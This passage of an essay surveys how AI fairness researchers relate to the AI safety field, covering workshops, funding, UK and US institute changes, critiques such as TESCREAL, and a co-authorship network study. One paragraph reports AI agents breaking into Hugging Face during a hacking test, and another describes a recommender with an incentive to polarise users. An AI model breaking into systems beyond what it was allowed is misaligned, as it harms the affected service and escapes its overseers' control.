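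Hanna Wallach at Microsoft also kept her research question, taking her work on the validity of measures from fairness to generative AI. In 2025 she co-wrote the paper on a science of evaluation with Weidinger, Deborah Raji (who had audited face-analysis services) and others.

### Kasirzadeh's change of agenda

Kasirzadeh trained first as a systems engineer. In an interview for Carnegie Mellon University's *Faculty Spotlight*, she recalls using Air Canada's data to design schedules for pilots and co-pilots, and seeing how such systems affect organisations. During a doctorate in applied mathematics she grew more interested in the values people build into these tools, and she then took a second doctorate, in philosophy, at Toronto. In 2021 she co-authored *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, the FAccT paper on what it would mean for "the same" applicant to have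 a different race.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh now studies risk governance and value alignment. Her governance work borrows from aviation safety and examines how to distinguish small, incremental risks from catastrophic ones, and when small risks add up to a systemic one. Her alignment work examines how to define and measure the human values that an AI system should respect. The Schmidt Sciences page *Atoosa Kasirzadeh* lists her 2023 fellowship under "Alignment" and describes her as a part-time research scientist at Google DeepMind. The Center for AI Safety lists her as a signatory of its 2023 statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

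Judging by the questions she now studies, Atoosa Kasirzadeh has moved from fairness to catastrophic risk and alignment, but in the interview she doesn't describe a break. Her interest in the values inside technical systems runs through all of her work, and she has stayed in the fairness community. The Knight First Amendment Institute's page *Atoosa Kasirzadeh* lists her as a member of FAccT's steering committee and a research affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Her 2026 comparison of the two literatures, written with Gyevnár, recommends that both sides work on the problems they share.

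### The Stanford workshop of 2023

Several of these people attended a workshop on 16 and 17 November 2023 that brought together AI safety researchers and researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Two Stanford institutes and a laboratory at the Australian National University (ANU) held the workshop. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) records both the talks and the disagreements.

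Shazeda Ahmed of the University of California, Los Angeles, opened by describing the safety community and its close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. She said that shared beliefs had helped the community to organise. The community has its own forums, careers advice, forecasting sites and prizes. In the discussion she suggested that fairness researchers could learn from this.

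Dylan Hadfield-Mennell of MIT then used a result from technical safety to argue for including more people. He and Simon Zhuang had proved that if an agent cares about several independent things but optimises a measure that covers only some of them, the result can eventually become arbitrarily bad by the agent's own standards, because the optimiser takes resources from whatever the measure leaves out. Hadfield-Mennell replaced the single agent with a group of people who each care about something different.

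For example, suppose a platform has 90 moderators, 30 for each of three languages, and its measure of quality covers only two of the languages. A system that maximises the measure will keep moving moderators out of the third language until the split is 45, 45 and 0, which leaves its speakers worse off than before. Some of the audience doubted how well the proof fits real systems, because it assumes that the things people care about are independent. If many of the moderators read two of the languages, speakers of the third might not lose out.

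Teams at two companies described attempts to involve more people in fine-tuning a model. Nahema Marchal and Gabriel, who both co-wrote the DeepMind framework, had run focus groups with women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latino people in the United States. Researchers turned the discussions into rules for a model and asked experts to check them. The rules differed in important ways from those that developers had written. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described a survey in which a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a model and could propose new ones. His team trained one model on the rules with enough public support and another on the company's own rules. The two models performed equally well, and the one trained on the publicly supported rules showed slightly less bias on a standard test.

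Audience members objected that keeping only rules with broad support may favour the majority's views. They also asked whether a company should run such a process and whether advocacy groups should take part. Nathan Lambert, of the AI research institute AI2, questioned the underlying technique, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The technique assumes, for instance, that preferences are stable over time and that ratings from different people can be added together. Outsiders can't easily check these assumptions because most companies keep the relevant models private.

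In Ganguli's project, a bias test from fairness research moved into safety research without its inventors and became a way to judge an alignment method. The workshop is weaker evidence that people moved, because Valenzuela and Harding's account, written for one of the hosts, records who spoke but not what anyone did afterwards. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, mentions that the co-organiser Seth Lazar, of ANU, and other participants were planning more events.

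### Auditors and the 2026 fairness conference

Some of the workshop's speakers still work on evaluation outside the leading AI companies. At Stanford, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, presented a plan for evaluating the social impact of generative AI, including bias, privacy, and effects on the environment and on workers who moderate data. In 2026 she helped present a FAccT tutorial on Every Eval Ever, an open project that puts scattered evaluation results into one format so that people who can't afford to run the tests can still compare models.

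Shalaleh Rismani works on audits. At Stanford she presented a method from safety engineering in which analysts start from the losses people want to avoid, map who controls what, and look for control actions that could lead to a loss. She acknowledged that the method assumes people already know which losses matter, which is harder to know for a chatbot that can be asked anything. Her 2026 tutorial with Tamara Paris and Prakhar Ganesh, also of McGill University, covered how companies can cheat in audits. Most audits rely on the company's cooperation, and the presenters cited the Dieselgate scandal, in which a carmaker's engines performed better in tests than on the road, as a warning.

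The case for independent access rests on the same worry, because an auditor who sees only what a company chooses to release can't tell whether a reassuring result is representative. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford told the 2023 workshop about an index that scored companies on 100 indicators of transparency, from the data and labour behind a model to its effects once people use it. No developer disclosed those effects for its flagship model.

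Raji, now at the University of California, Berkeley, still studies how automated decisions affect people. Raji is also one of three presenters of a 2026 tutorial that brings causal inference back into fairness, on the grounds that a prediction becomes an intervention once somebody acts on it. Suppose a clinic can phone one of two patients to prevent a missed appointment. The first has an 80 per cent chance of missing it, whether or not the clinic calls. The second has a 40 per cent chance, which a call would reduce to 10 per cent. If the clinic ranks patients by risk, it will phone the first, and the call will make no difference. If it estimates the effect of calling, it will phone the second. Raji has sometimes worked under the heading of safety, as in the critique of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Roel Dobbe, but is still concerned with accountability.

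These tutorials were part of a wider turn at the conference. FAccT listed 22 tutorials for 2026, and three were mainly about safety or alignment:

- Roya Pakzad and Daniel Nissani showed how to test *guardrails*, the filters that block or flag what a chatbot receives and produces, in different languages and settings. They think researchers have neglected these filters in favour of the models.
- Daniel Mwesigwa, Xiyu Jenny Fu and Princewill Okoroafor sorted research on alignment into work on the model, on its interaction with people, and on governance. They wanted participants to find their own place on this map even if they don't call their work alignment.
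- Neelanjana Dutta argued that filters aren't enough for chatbots that advise parents or people in distress. A chatbot may correctly refer someone to a clinician whom they can't reach, for example because they are an immigrant without a regular doctor.

All three tutorials start from people who use present-day systems. None is mainly about keeping control of a system far more capable than its overseers, the problem that brought Carey and Everitt into the field. Tutorials are also a small part of a conference, so they show that safety has a place at FAccT but not how large that place is.

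### How governments changed the terms

The AI safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 might have employed fairness researchers and funded their work. The British one was partly concerned with social risks such as bias and misinformation (Meyer, 2025), alongside chemical weapons and loss of control. That changed on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

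Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to the chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees his department. The institute would concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He said his department was already handling bias through other projects, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports sociotechnical solutions to discrimination. He also warned that risks might come from AI models themselves and not only from the people who misuse them, so loss of control stayed within the institute's remit.

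People disagreed about how much had changed. Fortune (2025) quoted the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that its focus "from the start has been on security", which is hard to reconcile with its earlier interest in bias. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Kyle also said the work wouldn't change, while Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was deeply concerned. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory because using advanced AI in defence carries its own security risks. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, so unless the fairness projects have moved too, the two kinds of work are no longer in the same department.

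The US safety institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. According to *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025), which draws on a report in *Wired*, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of scientists who worked with the institute, and told them to give priority to reducing "ideological bias".

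The Trump administration used "bias" in AI to mean political slant, whereas fairness researchers such as Buolamwini and Gebru measured it as a difference in error rates between groups of people. In July 2025, President Trump banned federal agencies from buying chatbots with partisan bias, and his order counted diversity programmes and critical race theory as examples of it (Michigan Public, 2025). In his AI plan, he also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks, according to Brookings. A researcher who tests whether a hiring model marks down Black applicants might now find that work described as politically biased.

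The latest change came on 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and put more emphasis on innovation and the adoption of American technology. NIST had founded the consortium, which has more than 280 member organisations, alongside the institute. The National (2026) gave as background the Republican Party's 2024 promise to repeal President Biden's order on safe and trustworthy AI.

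The consortium still plans to use some methods from fairness and accountability research, though it has dropped some of the field's terms. One of its six task groups will write standard templates for documenting data sets and models, the kind of documentation that Raji and co-authors wanted internal auditors to collect. Another will develop tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. A third still has "bias" in its name, but NIST says it will cover misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks, with the purpose of helping intelligence analysts use language models. NIST is also restarting the group on chemical and biological security.

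### Openings for fairness researchers

The jobs and grants that fairness researchers could apply for rarely mention fairness. Most are for social science, measurement or security, so applicants would have to show how their fairness research is relevant to one of these areas.

**Company research.** On 18 June 2026 DeepMind advertised for a social scientist to study the world after artificial general intelligence. The advertisement, *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research* (2026), accepts doctorates in subjects such as sociology, law and philosophy, and also asks for two years of AI research and two years of work on a subject such as political institutions or relationships between people and AI. The post may have closed by October.

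The UK's AI Security Institute has offered researchers anywhere in the world up to £200,000 each. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* lists the topics as protecting critical industries, preventing misuse, and keeping oversight and control of AI systems. A study of why overworked staff ignore a system's warnings might fit because it concerns oversight, but a study of bias in hiring wouldn't. Applicants would need to check whether the fund is accepting proposals.

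NIST invited new members to the American consortium in May 2026, but only organisations can join, so a researcher would need a university or non-profit to apply. NIST takes complete applications in the order they arrive, and new members sign a research agreement. The consortium's groups on documentation and risk assessment are the closest to fairness research.

**Open projects.** Every Eval Ever accepts contributed evaluation results, and Mozilla AI has published an open framework that researchers can use to test guardrails in their own language. This work is unpaid, but a fairness researcher can start it without changing jobs. Weidinger's website also has an invitation to get in touch about sociotechnical evaluation.

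## Why did other fairness researchers decline to join?

Timnit Gebru had the background for work in safety evaluation. She co-ran a 2018 audit of face-analysis software and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which aims to counter the influence of big technology companies on AI research. But she has argued publicly against AI safety's priorities, its funders and its founding ideas, and other researchers in AI ethics have made similar arguments.

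Some of these critics would test a chatbot for harm to its users but don't want to call the work "safety". Some refuse to take the funders' money, whatever the topic. Others don't think the possible loss of control over advanced AI deserves their time. Not all of them are fairness researchers. Émile Torres, who has written with Gebru, is a philosopher who worked on AI safety and left, and several others are social scientists who study the field from outside.

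### The reply to the pause letter

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reprints the text, in which the signatories ask whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". More than 2,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They cited in support a 2021 FAccT paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major. The title refers to the idea that a language model strings words together by probability without understanding them.

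The four objected three days later, in a statement on the website of DAIR (2023). They supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it, which they had proposed in 2021. They also agreed that unelected technology leaders shouldn't make these decisions. But they thought the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from harm that was already happening. They said that companies were exploiting workers and taking data without permission, synthetic media were spreading, and a few people were gaining too much power.

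They also argued that such talk is itself harmful, because people who believe there is a mind behind a chatbot's answers trust the answers too much and may blame the machine for what its makers did. This argument does not depend on public attention being limited. The four wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

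They went too far in claiming that the letter addressed none of the current harms. Its signatories had asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and called for liability when AI causes harm. But the signatories proposed nothing for the workers and artists on DAIR's list. Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". The same article, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute.

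### Do warnings about extinction crowd out present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

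Emma Hoes said in the University of Zurich's press release that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further and called the distraction claim untrue. "Complements" here means that people who start to worry about one danger of AI tend to worry more about the others too.

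The experiments address a claim about what the public worries about. They don't measure how foundations spend money or how legislators spend time, which also concerned the critics. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the safety community, told Justin Hendrix (2024) in the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that policymakers who listen to people with "speculative risks" have less time for problems that already have testable solutions.

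Suppose a parliamentary committee spends ten days a year on AI, all on fraud and discrimination, until its members hear that AI might cause extinction. If they still spend ten days but give four to extinction, fraud and discrimination get only six, even if the members are as worried about them as before. If the alarm persuades them to spend twenty days and split them equally, fraud and discrimination still get ten. The survey results are consistent with both outcomes.

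The same question of displacement arises with funding. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for Carey's doctorate, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. That figure doesn't show whether fairness research would otherwise have received the money. On the safety side, *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that displacement probably hasn't happened.

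Government decisions in 2025 provide some evidence both for and against the view that AI safety displaces fairness. The UK's AI Security Institute dropped bias from its agenda but kept loss of control, which looks like displacement. In the United States, safety and fairness lost government support at the same time.

Extinction may also compete less strongly for public attention than the critics feared. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about it haven't mobilised people for long. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the threat to their own lives. They also cite evidence that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, safety advocates have a practical reason to talk about the harms DAIR listed.

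### Is the technology overstated?

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna expanded on the complaint about inflated claims in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They regard "AI" as largely a marketing term and argue that people who predict utopia and people who predict doom both exaggerate what the systems can do.

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, and Sayash Kapoor took a milder position that year in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to take decades because organisations are slow to adopt inventions. They accept that accidents and misuse can be serious, but would rather restrict what systems can do and make institutions more resilient than organise policy around a future superintelligence. They reject that framing of the problem, though some of their remedies would fit within safety research.

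A third version of the argument is political. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes talk of AGI as adding a "veneer of inevitability" to debates about AI, because if one company doesn't build it, another supposedly will. This gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the systems already affecting people.

The safety argument doesn't depend on AI systems having minds, so the objection about minds doesn't answer it. The recommender in the causal diagrams had an incentive to polarise its users whether or not it understood politics. A system could be a stochastic parrot in Bender's sense and still do damage if people gave it a badly chosen goal and enough access.

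The claim that loss of control is only hypothetical has also become harder to defend. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking abilities. The break-in doesn't show that extinction is likely. It also fits DAIR's view that the builders are responsible, since a company decided how to run the test. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that builders should limit what systems can reach fits the incident too. The critics' arguments described here all predate the incident, so we can't tell from them whether it changed anyone's mind.

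### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres also object to the ideas behind the pursuit of AGI, including the pursuit of "safe" AGI. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday* they call these ideas the TESCREAL bundle, an acronym for seven overlapping movements:

- *transhumanism*, the use of technology to enhance human beings radically;
- *extropianism* and *cosmism*, which add the settlement of space and the creation of new kinds of minds;
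- *singularitarianism*, the expectation that people will soon create a superhuman intelligence;
- *rationalism*, a community that tries to improve how people reason and decide;
- *effective altruism*, the movement to do the most good;
- *longtermism*, the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they first argue that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but nobody can properly test an undefined system such as "AGI" for safety. They then ask why so many people in AI treat building AGI as an unquestioned goal. Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive explains what most companies do but not why DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic exist. In Torres's account, the TESCREAL movement gave their founders the idea that superhuman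 AI would be the most important event in history.

The charge that these ideas are linked to eugenics rests on history. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper, describes two waves of eugenics. Eugenicists in the first wave tried to change populations by controlling who had children, while those in the second looked to technologies such as genetic engineering. Torres argues that first-wave eugenicists developed transhumanism, which is the backbone of the bundle. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper, summarises its conclusion that the old discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI, whose systems harm marginalised groups while talk of "safety" helps them evade accountability.

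Gebru gave a more personal reason at a 2023 event, as reported in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* More than ten years earlier, someone had told her that even a minute chance of a machine wiping out humanity mattered more than anything else, because so many people might live in the future. She found this ridiculous, but at first she could avoid the people who believed it. By 2023 they were at the forefront of funding in her field, and she felt they were "actually preventing me from doing my job".

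Ozy Brennan's reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the acronym picks out assumptions that outsiders might miss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of rationalism, and Marc Andreessen, an investor, both believe that human minds aren't special and that AI will do much to determine the future. They still disagree about AI research, which Yudkowsky wants to halt because he expects it to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks that delay will cost lives. Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the ideas as holding all of them, though an effective altruist may fear advanced AI and reject transhumanism. Torres concedes part of this, and told Hendrix that many people at the AI companies don't share these views or don't know how close their own views are to them.

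Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. If there were a 1 per cent chance that AI would kill all 8 billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths would be 80 million, and preventing this would matter greatly even to someone who gives no weight to future generations. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected number would be 8, and only the vast number of possible future people could make prevention a top priority. Gebru heard an argument of this second kind. According to Brennan, no significant number of people arrange their lives around such tiny odds. Those who work on AI risk generally expect powerful AI soon.

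The eugenic history is weak evidence against safety research as such. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced regression, which fairness researchers use routinely. Fear of losing control of machines also predates the TESCREAL movement. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people. Gebru and Torres's claim about the present matters more, but the effect of ideology is hard to isolate. IBM's and Microsoft's face-analysis services had large disparities when Gebru audited them, although neither company was founded to build AGI.

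A better reason for caution is that some of the field's vocabulary can mislead newcomers. Torres and Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, pointed out to Hendrix that some longtermists define an existential catastrophe as anything that prevents a future in which "posthuman" beings settle space. By that definition, an existential catastrophe could happen even if humanity survived unchanged. Researchers who want to prevent human extinction may therefore work with people who use the term differently, and would do well to ask what they mean.

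People can reject the movement and still take the problem seriously. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is much longer than the six months in the letter. Gebru and Torres end their paper by urging researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. Jenna Burrell, who edited the journal issue with Metcalf, gave Hendrix the example of a tool that only diagnoses disease, which people can understand and control more easily than one meant to answer every question. This advice addresses safety, but it doesn't help with the general systems that companies have already built.

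### Who pays, and who checks the claims?

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and several co-authors, appeared in the same issue of *First Monday* and examines how the safety field sustains itself. It describes the field as an *epistemic community*, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper covers the community's research as well as the forums, forecasts and prizes that Ahmed described at the 2023 Stanford workshop.

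It opens with an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence*, and finds forums about AI and the future of humanity. The student takes a job building language models, then spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. One community has thus supplied the student's reading, career, and standard for judging whether the work is good.

Funding draws more people into the community. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried backed the Future Fund, whose grants strengthened the community before his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt and the fund dissolved. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors had used such grants to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching without looking into the ideas behind the money. When asked whether the community had a culture of disclosure like the one for research funded by tobacco companies, she said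 it had the opposite, because she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's link to effective altruism.

Some people who take AI risk seriously concede part of this criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* observes that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and, in leaving academia's problems behind, may have lost some of its strengths. One drawback is that agreement within the group becomes less informative. If ten forecasters have all read the same essay, their ten similar forecasts may provide little more evidence than one. The forecasts could still be right, but an outsider has less reason to trust them. Parts of the field do submit to outside review, including the work on causal incentives, which appeared at conferences and in journals.

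The critics' own publication wasn't fully open either. Burrell and Metcalf told Hendrix that they had gathered papers on power that were having trouble getting published, and that the authors had reviewed one another's work. They believed that earlier reviewers had resisted criticism of the computing community. Safety researchers who publish on forums can also complain that conventional reviewers don't take their subject seriously. When someone posted the abstract and introduction of Ahmed's paper on LessWrong, the few comments were about how hard the text was to read, not whether it was correct.

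Researchers who object only to these funders can still work on the problem. The UK government, for example, has offered grants for research on keeping control of AI systems. Those who want to avoid technology fortunes have fewer options. Schmidt Sciences, which has supported Kasirzadeh and Jin, is funded by a former Google chief executive. In its 2023 statement, DAIR made a similar complaint about academics who depend financially on Silicon Valley, which could also describe many fairness researchers.

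### Who decides what counts as safety?

Seth Lazar, the philosopher who co-organised the 2023 Stanford workshop, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, objected that the field defines its task too narrowly. In their 2023 *Science* article, *AI safety on whose terms?*, they noted that AI companies said to be investing heavily in safety were also cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harm from current systems. The British government had meanwhile put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both current and potential dangers.

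Events have partly borne out their concern about who sets priorities, since the taskforce grew into the institute that later dropped bias from its priorities. But Lazar and Nelson didn't reject safety work, and Lazar is closer to joining the field on new terms than to declining. His *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* presents their article as a call for more safety work of a different kind. After the Stanford workshop, according to Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, he argued that setting goals such as "safety" takes deep technical work as well as an understanding of incentives and power.

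In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023), the policy director of Data & Society, is wary of the word "safety". Chen was responding to a speech in which Kamala Harris, then US vice president, said that AI safety must cover threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Many people welcomed this, but Chen objected that the speech still tied policy to "safe AI". The word can leave out some objections to AI. For example, even if a border checkpoint's face-recognition system were equally accurate for every group and always obeyed its operators, travellers could still reasonably object to being scanned.

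In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple view that would remove much of the dispute over the label. On this view, a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The audit of face-analysis software was then already safety research, and so is much of the critics' work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that safety researchers and organisations often think and talk about their field in ways that conflict with this view. A broader definition also wouldn't by itself change which projects a funder supports.

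Burrell's objection would hold even under a broad definition, because she finds fairness too narrow as well. She told Hendrix that researchers on algorithmic fairness usually study how to distribute something, such as loans, so that everyone gets a fair share. She was alarmed that automated decisions were replacing people's power to decide for themselves. She wants to ask when that is acceptable at all, and cites the European rule that lets people have a human review certain automated decisions. Her worry is close to the safety field's concern about human control, but she is thinking of the people a system judges, while Carey and Everitt wrote mostly about the people who operate it.

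### Dismissal from the safety side

Some safety advocates have treated fairness work as less important than their own. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, CNN asked him about Gebru's earlier warnings there. He replied that her concerns weren't as existentially serious as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. That gave someone who had spent years documenting harm to real people little reason to collaborate.

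Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe such behaviour on both sides as "radical confrontation", one of four ways the two fields deal with their differences. Safety advocates dismiss ethics research as non-technical or irrelevant to humanity's long-term future, while critics attribute malign intent to the founders of AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think this hostility puts off newcomers and leaves little room for people who are undecided. The LessWrong post that welcomed Hoes and Gilardi's findings about distraction was similarly hostile to Hoes, calling the phrase "sci-fi doom" in her announcement "beyond obnoxious".

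Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe a more respectable argument for setting ethics research aside, which they call the scoping argument. It holds that engineers can't easily turn a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" into a change in how they train a model. This is true of some criticism of institutions, which isn't addressed to engineers. But the argument fits fairness research poorly, because that field has produced error rates for each group, audit procedures and a mathematical definition that safety researchers borrowed.

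Some people in AI safety now see their lack of allies as their own failure. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges past conflict over priorities and finds significant overlap in what the different groups want from AI. Transformer's 2026 piece *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a technical community focused on extinction raised the alarm before building a coalition broad enough to turn public anxiety into political action. The artists, gig workers and content moderators whom DAIR wanted to include in 2023 would be obvious members of such a coalition.

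## How wide is the divide, and does it stop people from crossing?

Public quarrels like the one over the 2023 pause letter involve a few prominent people and reveal little about how thousands of other researchers work. Roytburg and Miller therefore counted who writes papers with whom, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined how researchers in each field write about the other. Both studies found that the two fields mostly keep to themselves. But neither asked researchers about changing fields, so their figures need careful interpretation when applied to careers.

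### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve conferences, mostly general ones on machine learning or language processing, but also FAccT and its sister conference on AI, ethics and society (AIES). They searched for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts and discard papers that weren't mainly about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Roytburg and Miller report that the yearly number of these papers rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024.

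Each paper's score is the share of its keyword matches that come from the safety list. The 2,874 papers that match only safety keywords are "pure safety", the 2,959 that match only ethics keywords are "pure ethics", and the 609 that match both are "mixed". Authors get a score from their papers in the same way. The network contains the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and links those who have written together.

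*Homophily* is the share of links that join people of the same group. Suppose three safety researchers, A, B and C, have all co-written papers with one another. Among three ethics researchers, D has written with E, and E with F. C has also written with D. If each co-writing pair counts as one link, five of the six links stay within a field, so homophily is 5/6, or 83 per cent. If the links had fallen at random, we would expect 40 per cent, because 6 of the 15 possible pairs are in the same field.

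The real network has almost the same homophily as the small example, 83.1 per cent. In the example, three of the four links involving a safety researcher stay within safety (75 per cent), compared with 73.5 per cent in the real network. For ethics, the example gives two links out of three, and the real figure is 68.2 per cent. These two percentages are lower than the overall one because a link between the fields counts against both. With two groups of roughly equal size, random links would give an overall figure of about 50 per cent.

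### How the labels shape the result

The 83.1 per cent must reflect which field authors lean towards, although Roytburg and Miller interpret it as the share of collaborations between authors who focus exclusively on one field. Anyone who has written with a pure safety author has at least one pure safety paper, so cannot be a pure ethics author. Links between the two pure groups are therefore impossible, yet about one link in six crosses the divide. The three percentages also fit together only if the network has exactly two groups, so the calculation must have placed at least some authors of mixed work on one side or the other.

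Among authors with two or more papers, 51 per cent have published in both safety and ethics, 27 per cent only in safety and 22 per cent only in ethics. This is compatible with high homophily, since someone with nine ethics papers and one safety paper is in the first group but would still lean towards ethics.

The 51 per cent figure exaggerates how many people work in both fields, because the keywords are broad. "Testing", "validation" and "interpretability" are on the safety list, and "transparency" is on the ethics list. An audit of hiring software that describes its testing would match both lists. About one paper in ten is mixed. If every paper had that chance of being mixed, someone who wrote five papers would have a 39 per cent chance of having at least one mixed paper without changing subject.

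The labels also come from the same papers that create the links. Suppose a researcher with one ethics paper writes a safety paper with a safety researcher. The ethics researcher's score moves from 0 to 0.5, halfway to the safety side, and the link may then count as a collaboration within safety. To check their result, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels among the authors and found that the observed homophily was significantly higher. But shuffling also separates the labels from the papers that produced them, so some of the difference comes from how the labels were made. A fairer test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they didn't write together.

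Their checks on the filtering are more reassuring. On 225 hand-sorted papers, the keyword search found 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but it also let through many that it should have rejected. They therefore added the language model, whose decisions on a sample of 120 papers agreed closely with those of two human annotators. This shows that the papers belong in the study, but not that the keywords sorted them correctly into safety and ethics. They also told the model to count as safety any new method that makes language models less likely to produce harmful content, a much wider definition than the one Carey and Everitt started from.

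### Bridges and distances

In the six-person example, every path from A to an ethics researcher passes through C, so the two groups would lose contact if C left. Roytburg and Miller looked for people like C by finding the shortest path between each safety author and each ethics author. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors, about 230 people, lie on 88.1 per cent of these paths, and the best-connected 1 per cent lie on 58.0 per cent. (The abstract refers to 5 per cent of papers, but the figures are for authors.) They conclude that contact between the fields is fragile.

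But when Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the top 5 per cent still lay on 86.4 per cent of the paths between the two made-up groups. This suggests that a few prolific people connect almost everyone in this network, whatever their subject. Losing them would damage contact within each field as well as between the two.

The distances between authors show a similar pattern. The table gives the share of author pairs connected in a given number of steps, where each step goes from one author to a co-author.

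| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

In the real network, 16.9 per cent of mixed pairs (authors from different fields) are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled, so there is a gap. But two ethics authors are even less likely to be that close. By seven steps, the difference between same-field and mixed pairs is no longer statistically significant. At three steps, which is closer to the range in which one colleague might introduce another, ethics authors reach their own field slightly more often than the other.

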